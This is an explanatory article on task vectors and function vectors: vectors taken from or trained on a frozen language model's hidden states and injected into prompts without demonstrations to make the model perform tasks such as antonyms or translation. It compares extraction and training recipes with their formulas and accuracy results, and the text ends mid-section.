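# Adding vectors to the hidden layers of frozen language models to make them perform a task

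## What are in-context learning and activation injection?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Activation injection is an experimental technique in which a researcher changes some of the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt and observes the effect on the output. In 2023 two research groups combined them. Each took a single vector from a model that was processing examples of a task, put it into the same model on a prompt without examples, and found that it often made the model perform the task; a vector with this effect is called a task vector.

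### In-context learning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Take the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →". The two complete pairs are demonstrations of the task, and "big" is the query, the new input that needs an output. A capable model gives "small" a high probability. Without the demonstrations, nothing in the prompt indicates that an opposite should follow, so "bigger", "large" or the French "grand" would fit about as well as "small".

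Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, measured this difference on English adjectives. LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, gave the right antonym for 80% of queries with demonstrations and 19% without them. It presumably got some right without demonstrations because an opposite is one natural way to continue. The same model scored zero without demonstrations when the task was to capitalize a letter.

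In-context learning became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt and no further training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as learning that occurs during inference, while the model is in use. But "learning" may not be the right word. The 2020 paper deliberately left open whether the model acquires a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training data. This matters for task vectors because a few thousand numbers could more plausibly select a skill the model already has than contain a new one.

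In 2020, Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" to describe a prompt with no demonstrations but with an instruction in plain language, such as a request to translate. In the later experiments on task vectors, a zero-shot prompt contains only the query, as in "big →".

### How the last token's hidden state forms

The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-3 and its successors. Such a model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that both groups used, has 28 layers, and its hidden states are vectors of 4,096 numbers.

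For the antonym prompt the hidden state to watch is that of the last token, the arrow after "big", because the model computes the next word from it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write its construction as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. Every layer adds and none overwrites. GPT-J has 16 attention heads per layer, so the arrow's final hidden state is a sum of 477 vectors: the one it started with, 28 feed-forward outputs and 448 head outputs.

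A feed-forward block takes in the hidden state of one token and returns a vector for that same token. On its own it could never bring "cold" or "down" to the final arrow. Attention heads do this, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the operation into steps:

- The head gives a weight to the current token and to each token before it. The weights add up to one, and later tokens get none.
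- It multiplies each token's hidden state by a matrix that extracts some of the information there.
- It adds up the extracted vectors according to the weights.
- It multiplies the sum by a second matrix and adds the result to the current token's hidden state.

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. But their description of attention heads as separate components whose outputs add up holds for models of any size, because it is an algebraic rewriting of the standard design. They also observe that what a component adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

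So if the arrow's hidden state in the antonym prompt contains any information about the task, attention heads must have moved that information, or what was needed to compute it, from the demonstrations to the arrow. They can't do this in the zero-shot prompt because it has no demonstrations.

### Injection: adding and replacing

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations, which include hidden states, are the numbers it computes for each prompt. A model is frozen if its weights stay as training left them. Injection changes only the activations, so the model remains frozen and the change does not carry over to the next prompt. Current work on steering models, such as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the same definition. The intervention modifies the hidden state during a run, the weights stay fixed, and the remaining layers process the modified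 state.

To test an injection, we can run the model twice on the prompt "big →" and compare the probability of "small". In the second run, we add a vector to the arrow's hidden state after, for example, layer 9, and layers 10 to 28 continue from the changed state. The prompt and weights are the same in both runs, so any difference between the outputs comes from the added vector. The vector itself comes from earlier runs on prompts with demonstrations.

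There are two ways to make the change, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, cover both with one formula:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha\, h_\ell + \lambda\, v$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the researcher adds the vector $v$, scaled by the injection strength $\lambda$, to the hidden state, as Todd and colleagues do. When $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, $v$ replaces the hidden state, which is the method Hendel and colleagues use.

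Replacing the arrow's hidden state discards everything it had accumulated up to that layer, including any information about "big". The model can still produce the right answer because attention heads in later layers can use the hidden state of "big", which is one position earlier and remains intact. Hendel and colleagues note that the arrow in their zero-shot prompt could be any token, since the replacement overrides it.

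Adding a vector keeps the existing hidden state and adds one more term to the sum, as every attention head does. Unlike replacing the state, it requires choosing a strength for the vector. It may also produce a hidden state that no actual prompt would, whereas a replacement copied from another run is a state the model has already produced.

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains such methods to non-experts using two prompts about landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model then runs on the Colosseum prompt again, with one activation copied from the Eiffel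 Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to bring about the answer.

### Cause and correlation

An easier way to look for the task would be to search the activations for a pattern, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states. If a probe could predict from the arrow's hidden state whether the demonstrations showed antonyms or French translations, that would establish that the two kinds of prompt affect the hidden state differently. But the probe might be detecting only the presence of French words, and the later layers might not use that information.

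*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both problems. For instance, a probe for a word's part of speech can succeed by detecting how frequent the word is, because the two correlate. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also distinguishes information present in a model's activations from information the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

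The logit lens also reads hidden states without changing them. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer, or any vector of the same length, by the output matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer, to produce a ranked list of words. The list shows only the information that this matrix can extract, and it does not show whether the model uses that information.

Injection tests more directly whether the model uses the information in a vector. If "small" becomes more probable on "big →" after the injection, the vector caused the rise, because nothing else differed. Good evidence is a shift towards the right answer across many queries ("small" for "big", "dry" for "wet"). Almost any large disturbance changes the output somehow, but a random one would be unlikely to produce this shift.

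A failed injection is harder to interpret, because the strength may have been too low, or the layer too late for the rest of the model to act on the vector. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which seems too strong a conclusion for injection in general. A successful injection shows that the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task on a prompt without demonstrations, but the model may do something different when demonstrations are present.

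### Origin of the idea and its names

Researchers were adding vectors to frozen language models before anyone used the method for tasks. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, dates his own work on this to 2019, when he and his co-workers made LSTMs, a pre-transformer type of language model, reproduce chosen sentences by adding one vector at every step. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2, a small transformer. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model generate it. The model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly when they added the vector at the first position in layer 6 or 7 of 12.

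To change a sentence's sentiment, Subramani and colleagues then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" had no effect at strength 1.0, but at strength 1.5 the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting it from the vector for one sentence at strength 1.5 made the model repeat "taste is bitter".

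In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (August 2023) computed the vector without a search. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. GPT-2-XL had continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", but with the vector added, it continued with a declaration of love. When they added a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

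Sentiment and topic are in one respect easier targets than a task, because a vector for positive sentiment can push every output the same way, while an antonym vector has to lead from "big" to "small" and also from "small" to "big". Todd and colleagues show that no fixed shift between word vectors can do this. If $\mathrm{vec}(\text{big}) + v = \mathrm{vec}(\text{small})$ and $\mathrm{vec}(\text{small}) + v = \mathrm{vec}(\text{big})$, adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero and the two word vectors would be identical. An injected vector that produces antonyms in both directions must therefore work by triggering computation in the later layers.

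Two papers reported such vectors in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues took the arrow's hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations and tested it on 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms and capital cities. Todd and colleagues built their "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads and assembled more than 40 tasks. They describe the other group's finding as related to their own. Hendel and colleagues point to work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick from the same year, in which a single vector also encodes a learned function. In November 2023, Liu, Xing and Zou introduced "in-context vectors", which also convey the content of demonstrations by shifting a model's hidden states. The early experiments covered few models. When Da Silva and colleagues tried function vectors and Hendel's task vectors on 36 models in 2025, the effect varied widely between models.

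The names need some care. "Steering vector" originally had a strict sense, a vector that makes the model generate one particular sentence exactly; as Subramani remarks, people now use it for vectors that push towards a concept or attribute. "Task vector" is worse, because it has two meanings that are both current. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced it for a difference between weights:

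$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights of a pre-trained model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for its weights after further training on a task. Adding $\tau$ to the weights gives the model the ability to do the task, and subtracting it removes that ability. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues knew of this use and say in a footnote that they "overload the term".

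The two kinds of task vector have little in common beyond their purpose. A weight-difference task vector requires training, and adding it produces a different model that behaves differently on every prompt. It also has as many entries as the model has weights. For GPT-J, that would be about 6 billion, compared with 4,096 for a task vector made from activations.

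## How is a task vector obtained from a model?

Researchers either extract a task vector from a model's activations as it processes demonstrations, or train one by gradient descent. Both 2023 papers used extraction. The simplest way to extract a vector is to average the activations.

### Averaging the last token's hidden state

Todd and colleagues began with this recipe as a quick test. They collected many prompts for one task, each with its own demonstrations and query, and averaged the last token's hidden state after a chosen layer:

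$$\bar h_\ell^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$, and $h_\ell(p)$ is the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The average includes only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first, so it comes from successful in-context learning. When the antonym average from layer 12 was added to the last token's hidden state in a zero-shot prompt with a new query, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

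Averaging is meant to separate the task from the query. Information about "big" is in only one of the prompts, so it should contribute little to the average, while information about antonyms is in all of them. But the average also keeps everything else the prompts share, such as their layout and the identity of the last token. The zero-shot prompt's hidden state already contains much of this information, so adding the vector duplicates it.

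### A dummy query and a prompt without demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues need only one prompt with demonstrations. In their illustration, the task is to name the colour of a food and the real query is "Corn":

1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". "Plum" is a dummy query, and nobody needs its answer.
2. Record the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
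3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the output is "Yellow".

If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x'$ for the dummy query, $x$ for the real one and $T$ for the model, the recipe is

$$\theta = h_L([S, x']), \qquad \hat y = T\big([x, \to] \,\big|\, h_L := \theta\big)$$

Step 1 uses a dummy query because attention heads in the first $L$ layers can read the query. If step 1 used "Corn", the arrow's hidden state might already contain "yellow" by layer $L$, and the injection would copy that answer into the second run. With "Plum" instead, anything the vector contains about the query is wrong for "Corn".

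The second run leaves out the demonstrations so that $\theta$ is the model's only source of information about the task. In an ordinary prompt, the layers after $L$ can still attend to "Apple → Red" directly, so if the demonstrations were present in step 3, the model could give the right answer without using $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues need both this precaution and the earlier one because they want to show that in-context learning splits into two stages, one that turns demonstrations into a vector without using the query, and one that applies the vector to the query without using the demonstrations.

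They also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it in the first $L$ layers, but this performed poorly. This may be because the model is never trained on an arrow that can't attend to its query, whereas "Plum →" is an ordinary input.

The recipe does not specify the layer $L$. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, labelled queries set aside for such choices, and picked the best. So although one prompt is enough to produce the vector, choosing the layer takes more labelled data.

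*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) writes this procedure as an addition, with $v = h_L([S, x']) - h_L([x])$. Adding $v$ to $h_L([x])$ gives exactly $h_L([S, x'])$, the same result as replacement. In this form, though, $v$ is different for every real query.

### Function vectors: finding the heads that matter

A hidden state is a sum of hundreds of terms, many of which may be irrelevant to the task, so Todd and colleagues looked for the relevant ones. They considered only terms that come from attention heads, because only attention heads move information between tokens.

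They first compute each head's average output at the last token, over 100 intact prompts with ten demonstrations each. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ this is

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they make 25 shuffled-label prompts for the task. "Hot → cold, up → down, big →" might become "hot → down, up → cold, big →", which has the same words and layout but no longer shows antonyms. They run the model on such a prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

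$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. They repeat this for every head and average over the shuffled prompts of each task, then over tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{25} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{k,i})$$

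Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tilde p_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for the $k$-th task. For GPT-J, $N$ is 18, counting the tasks on which the model does better with demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common answer. The heads with the highest average indirect effect form a set $\mathcal A$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

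$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The set of heads is the same for every task, and only the averages in the sum differ.

**An example with invented numbers.** Suppose a model has three attention heads, A, B and C, whose outputs are vectors of two numbers. On two intact antonym prompts, head A outputs (3, 1) and (1, 1), which average to (2, 1). Head B outputs (0, 1) and (0, 3), with average (0, 2), and head C outputs (5, −4) and (7, −4), with average (6, −4). We then shuffle the labels in both prompts and patch one head at a time:

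| Run (all numbers invented) | Probability of "small" after "big" | Probability of "dry" after "wet" | Causal indirect effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.10 | 0.20 | none | none |
| Head A patched | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Head B patched | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Head C patched | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.00 and −0.01 | −0.005 |

If we keep the best two heads, the antonym function vector is (2, 1) + (0, 2) = (2, 3). We leave out head C, even though it has the largest output, because patching it doesn't help.

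If we add a second task, translation, on which the average effects of A, B and C are 0.01, 0.00 and 0.05, the heads' averages over both tasks are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.0225. The best two heads are now A and C, so the antonym vector becomes (2, 1) + (6, −4) = (8, −3). It includes C, which does nothing for antonyms, and omits B, which helps. This problem is limited in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues found that much the same heads had large effects on every task, but it comes up again in later work.

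The largest average indirect effect of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head raises the correct answer's probability by much more than five percentage points on average. These effects may be small partly because shuffled prompts still contain useful information. GPT-J answered an average of 39% of queries correctly on them across six tasks, presumably because the outputs in the prompts still show what kind of word should follow. The test therefore favours heads that convey the relation between input and output over heads that convey only the type of output.

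For GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks began to level off at about ten heads, so Todd and colleagues used ten. They increased the number roughly in proportion to model size, using 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and 100 in Llama 2 70B. This is about 2% of the heads in both GPT-J (10 of 448) and Llama 2 70B (100 of 5,120). So few heads may not be enough in every model.

They usually add the finished vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's ten heads include some in layers 8, 12 and 24, so the output of a head in layer 24 enters the model fifteen layers early. Todd and colleagues justify summing across layers on the grounds that all layers add to the same running sum and that earlier work had swapped adjacent layers with little effect, though layers 9 and 24 are far from adjacent.

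### What the choice of heads depends on

Searching for heads takes a lot of computation. Each shuffled prompt needs one run per head, so GPT-J's 448 heads, 25 prompts and 18 tasks require 201,600 patched runs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs a single run without patching. It ranks heads by how far their outputs depart from a baseline. Subtracting the baseline is essential. When heads were ranked only by the size of their outputs, the resulting vector scored zero on the capital-city task at every injection strength, because the ranking had selected heads like C in the example, whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task.

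Yang and colleagues point out that testing heads one at a time also ignores how the heads depend on each other. For instance, if two heads convey the same information, patching either one might restore most of the effect, and the ranking would then put both in the sum.

Choosing heads by a different criterion can also produce an almost entirely different set. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the causal ranking with a ranking of heads by how similarly their outputs represent a concept across prompt formats. The two top-20 lists had almost no heads in common, although both kinds of head were in similar layers. The function vector is therefore the sum of the outputs of the heads that do best on a particular test, and shouldn't be taken as the model's only representation of the task.

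The 100 prompts are less essential. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds a function vector from a single prompt by using the heads' outputs on that prompt instead of their averages, which makes it possible to study how individual demonstrations contribute. Injecting a vector can also involve a lot of tuning. The paper searches strengths from 0.5 to 4 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 1 to 30 for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, whereas Todd and colleagues add the vector at strength 1.

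### Subtracting activations without demonstrations

The mean-difference recipe returns to whole hidden states and fixes the most obvious problem with plain averages. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computes it for every layer from 15 inputs with correct demonstrations and 15 zero-shot prompts:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb E\big[h_\ell^{\text{with demonstrations}}\big] - \mathbb E\big[h_\ell^{\text{zero-shot}}\big]$$

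This method is the same as Turner and colleagues' subtraction of "Hate" from "Love", except that it uses averages instead of single prompts. Nadaf calls the result a function vector, although the method doesn't select attention heads.

In an idealized case, the subtraction isolates the task's contribution to the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a part $c$ that all prompts share, a part $t$ for the task and a part $q$ for the query. The average hidden state is $c + t + \bar q$ for prompts with demonstrations and $c + \bar q$ for zero-shot prompts with the same queries, so the difference is $t$. Adding it to the state $c + q$ of a new zero-shot prompt gives $c + t + q$, the state that demonstrations would have produced. Adding the demonstration average without subtracting would give $2c + t + q + \bar q$. Real hidden states may not separate into parts this way, and $t$ also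 includes anything that demonstrations of any task would add, such as the effect of a longer prompt. Subtracting an average over shuffled-label prompts instead would presumably remove more of these shared effects.

Nadaf tries eight injection strengths between 0.5 and 5, refines the search around the best one, and reports the best accuracy over all strengths and layers. This is a reasonable way to measure the vector's best performance, but a user who had to choose the strength and layer in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

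### Training the vector directly

Yang and colleagues don't extract anything. They add a vector $\theta$ to a hidden state, start with labelled examples such as "big" and "small", and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta, \mathbb L, \mathbb P)$$

where $x$ is a query without demonstrations, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb L$ and $\mathbb P$ are the layers and token positions of the injection. For answers of several tokens, they average the log probabilities. The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. At each step, the gradient indicates how to change the entries of $\theta$ to lower the loss, and the model's own weights stay frozen.

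A vector has one trained parameter for each entry in the hidden state, or 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The method can also use several vectors at once, one for each combination of layer and position. Vectors at the last five tokens of one layer would have 20,480 parameters in total. The last token doesn't have to be included, and Yang and colleagues also trained a vector for the fourth token of the prompt.

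Training for the antonym task used 240 word pairs, plus another 160 to decide when to stop. It ran for at most ten rounds of 100 examples and ended early if accuracy on the 160 pairs did not improve for two rounds.

In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vector reached an average accuracy of 83.5% on seven datasets, compared with 37.8% for the 2023 hidden-state method and 37.3% for function vectors. Training vectors for the last five positions raised the average to 86.4%. But vectors at five positions in every fourth layer reached only 51.4%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the simplest tasks. The comparison with extracted vectors is not quite even, because the learned vector was trained on hundreds of labelled examples, while the extracted ones came from prompts with eight demonstrations. The gap also varies by layer.

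The learned vector did well even against methods designed to adapt models. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, it scored 92.9%. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, scored 91.6% with twice as many parameters.

A learned vector is weaker evidence about in-context learning than an extracted one. The model computed the extracted vector, or at least the pieces of it, from demonstrations, so if injecting it produces antonyms, those activations encoded enough about the task to cause that. A learned vector never comes from a prompt with demonstrations, and it may be one that the model would not compute on any prompt. If it works, it shows that some vector can make the frozen model do the task, perhaps through a mechanism that in-context learning doesn't use. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and co-workers in which an injection took effect through "dormant pathways",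 disconnected from where the information appeared to be encoded.

An extracted vector may fail because of how it was extracted, even if another vector at the same layer would work. If gradient descent on plenty of examples finds no vector that works at a given layer, that is fairly good evidence that no single vector there would work, though the optimization might have got stuck.

The distinction between the two kinds isn't absolute, because choosing a layer, a strength or a set of heads by their effect on correct answers is also a search guided by labels. But searching over a few dozen layers and strengths gives far less freedom to create a new solution than adjusting 4,096 numbers.

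### Learning how much each head counts

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, combine extraction and training. A function vector counts every selected head equally and ignores the rest. They give each head a weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ and build a separate vector for every layer from that layer's own heads:

$$v_\ell^{\,t} = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

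The head outputs are averages over prompts with demonstrations, as before, and gradient descent sets only the weights, one for each of GPT-J's 448 heads. During training, the model runs on shuffled-label prompts with the vectors added at all layers, and the loss is again the negative log probability of the correct answer. Each layer of GPT-J has 16 heads, so each vector can only be a mixture of 16 averaged head outputs, a much tighter restriction than Yang and colleagues impose.

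Saglam and colleagues compared this method with four others on GPT-J, using 15 tasks, each with zero-shot and five-shot prompts. Their method had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons. For zero-shot English-to-French translation, it scored 53.5%, against 23.4% for function vectors. The exception was picking out place names from a sentence with zero-shot prompts, where function vectors scored 37.9% and their method scored 27.3%.

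The method needs far more data and computation than the 2023 methods. Saglam and colleagues prepared 10,000 samples for each task and trained for about 120,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or roughly 31 million prompts. They found no meaningful pattern in the learned weights, so the method improves accuracy but reveals little about which heads matter.

### Faster selection, and returning each output to its own head

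*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) changes both how attention heads are selected and how the vector is injected. It uses instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of demonstrations, so its results may not fully apply to in-context learning from examples.

They select heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the probability of the correct answer and works backwards through the layers, dividing the credit among the components. They mark by hand the few words that define the task in each instruction, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". A head's score is the total positive credit for its attention from the last token to those words. One forward and one backward pass score all heads. Averaged over three models, this method processed 1,339 samples per minute, compared with three for the causal search, a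 speed-up of about 500 times.

The new selection also raised accuracy, by up to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain depends on using one set of heads for all tasks. The shared set chosen by the causal ranking failed almost completely on capitalization and translation, while the one chosen by the new ranking worked to some degree. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the causal ranking did about as well as the new one. That fits the invented example above, where averaging over tasks excluded a head needed for antonyms. The new method's main advantages are therefore speed and a better shared set.

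Their other change, distributed injection, puts each head's average output back at that head's own place in the network, instead of summing the outputs and injecting them at one chosen layer. Layer 24's output therefore no longer enters at layer 9. Distributed injection raised accuracy in all three models and with both ways of selecting heads, by up to 0.156. With both changes, Llama 3.2 3B answered a remark about Yellowstone partly in Spanish after an injection for English-to-Spanish translation, whereas it stayed in English with a standard function vector.

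The heads from the two rankings were mostly different here too, even where accuracies were similar, so more than one set of heads can evidently induce the same task.

### Matching the predictions made with demonstrations

Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the whole set of probabilities instead. If a task vector replaces the demonstrations $Z$, the model should give every possible answer about the same probability with the vector as with the demonstrations. Their measure is the average discrepancy over queries:

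$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, v)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Computing it doesn't require correct answers. For four existing methods on four classification datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when the divergence was lower, and most of the correlations had an absolute value above 0.6.

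They then designed a method to make the discrepancy small. It takes 256 unlabelled queries and runs the model on each with and without 30 demonstrations. Ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while keeping its coefficients small, then finds a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two final hidden states from the zero-shot one:

$$v(x) = W\, h_{\text{zero-shot}}(x) \approx h_{\text{demonstrations}}(x) - h_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)$$

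The method solves a single system of equations, without gradient descent. For a new query, it computes $v(x)$ and adds it at the final layer.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 75.5% accuracy across eight classification datasets, compared with 70.8% for the best earlier method tested and 82.7% with the demonstrations themselves. On Llama 2 13B, it beat the best earlier method by 9.2 percentage points. Extraction took 43 seconds, compared with 199 for a function vector and 28 for the method of Hendel and colleagues. Each query then took about a tenth as long as it did with 30 demonstrations. An extended version transferred vectors from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one, which raised the smaller model's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%.

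But this is a task vector only in a loose sense. A matrix of about 16.8 million numbers stays fixed for the task, while the vector changes with every query, so the argument that no constant shift can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big" doesn't apply. The method also adds the vector after the last layer, so no later layers can process it and it has to change the prediction directly. The method imitates the result of in-context learning well on classification tasks, but it reveals less than the 2023 methods about how a model represents a task partway through its layers.

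### What each recipe needs

Three of these papers use the abbreviation "LTV" for different methods. It stands for "learned task vector" in Yang and colleagues, "learnable task vector" in Saglam and colleagues, and "linear task vector" in Kwon and colleagues.

| Recipe | Data and computation | Chosen or fitted | What goes into the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state (Todd and colleagues) | Many prompts with demonstrations, one run each | Layer | The average, added at one layer |
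| Dummy query (Hendel and colleagues) | One prompt with demonstrations, plus labelled queries for choosing the layer | Layer | One hidden state, replacing another |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Per task, 100 intact and 25 shuffled-label prompts; one patched run per head and shuffled prompt | Set of heads | Sum of average head outputs, added at one layer |
| Mean difference (Nadaf) | 15 inputs with demonstrations and 15 without | Layer and strength | Difference of averages, added at one layer |
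| Learned task vector (Yang and colleagues) | Labelled examples (400 for antonyms, including those for early stopping); gradient descent | Every entry of each vector | Trained vectors, added at any layers and positions |
| Weighted heads (Saglam and colleagues) | 10,000 samples per task; gradient descent | One weight per head | A weighted sum of head outputs at every layer |
| Relevance-based selection with distributed injection (Pham and colleagues) | Instructions with hand-marked task words; one forward and one backward pass per sample | Set of heads | Each head's average output, at its own head |
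| Linear map (Kwon and colleagues) | 30 demonstrations and 256 unlabelled queries; one regression | A matrix | A different vector for each query, added at the final layer |

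## Does injecting the vector reproduce few-shot performance?

Few-shot performance is a model's accuracy when its prompt contains a few demonstrations. Injecting a vector recovers much of this accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. The recovered share ranges from about half to about nine tenths in the two 2023 papers, but their tasks and measures of recovery differed.

### Function vectors on zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

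Todd and colleagues report their main results for six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalizing words, naming countries' capitals, translating from English to French, and forming past tenses and plurals. They added each function vector to the last token's hidden state at one fixed layer per model, using both zero-shot prompts and prompts with ten shuffled-label demonstrations. They then counted how often the model's top prediction was the correct answer.

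| Model and injection | Zero-shot prompts | Shuffled-label prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no injection | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, no injection | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, no injection | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

GPT-NeoX has 20 billion weights, more than three times as many as GPT-J, but its function vectors do no better than GPT-J's. So size alone doesn't explain the higher zero-shot score of Llama 2 70B.

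The averages hide large differences between tasks. In a separate breakdown for GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 83.2% for capital cities, 70.5% for capitalization, 48.2% for antonyms and only 19.7% for past tenses. (These scores average about 52% over the six tasks, a little below the 57.5% in the main results.)

Shuffled-label prompts have much higher baselines than zero-shot prompts because their example outputs still show what kind of word should follow. On a shuffled-label prompt, the vector has to add only the relation between input and output, which probably also explains why the plain average of hidden states does so well on these prompts and so badly on zero-shot ones. The shuffled-label test is also less independent than the zero-shot test, because Todd and colleagues had chosen the heads by their effect on shuffled-label prompts.

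The zero-shot scores of 9.5% for plain averages and 57.5% for function vectors somewhat exaggerate the advantage of function vectors. Both scores are for layer 9, the layer used for function vectors. On antonyms, the plain average reached 24.3% at layer 12, though this is still only about half of the function vector's 48.2%.

On 34 further tasks, function vectors reached 46.1% accuracy on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Many of these tasks ask the model to pick something out of the query, such as the one animal in a list of words. Todd and colleagues used no tasks of this kind to choose the heads, so the result is some evidence that the heads are useful beyond the tasks used to choose them. But the paper gives no average baseline for the 34 tasks, which would help because a model picking at random from a list of three words would be right a third of the time.

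### What the percentages count

The main accuracies of Todd and colleagues include only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. GPT-J's 57.5% is therefore a share of its few-shot successes:

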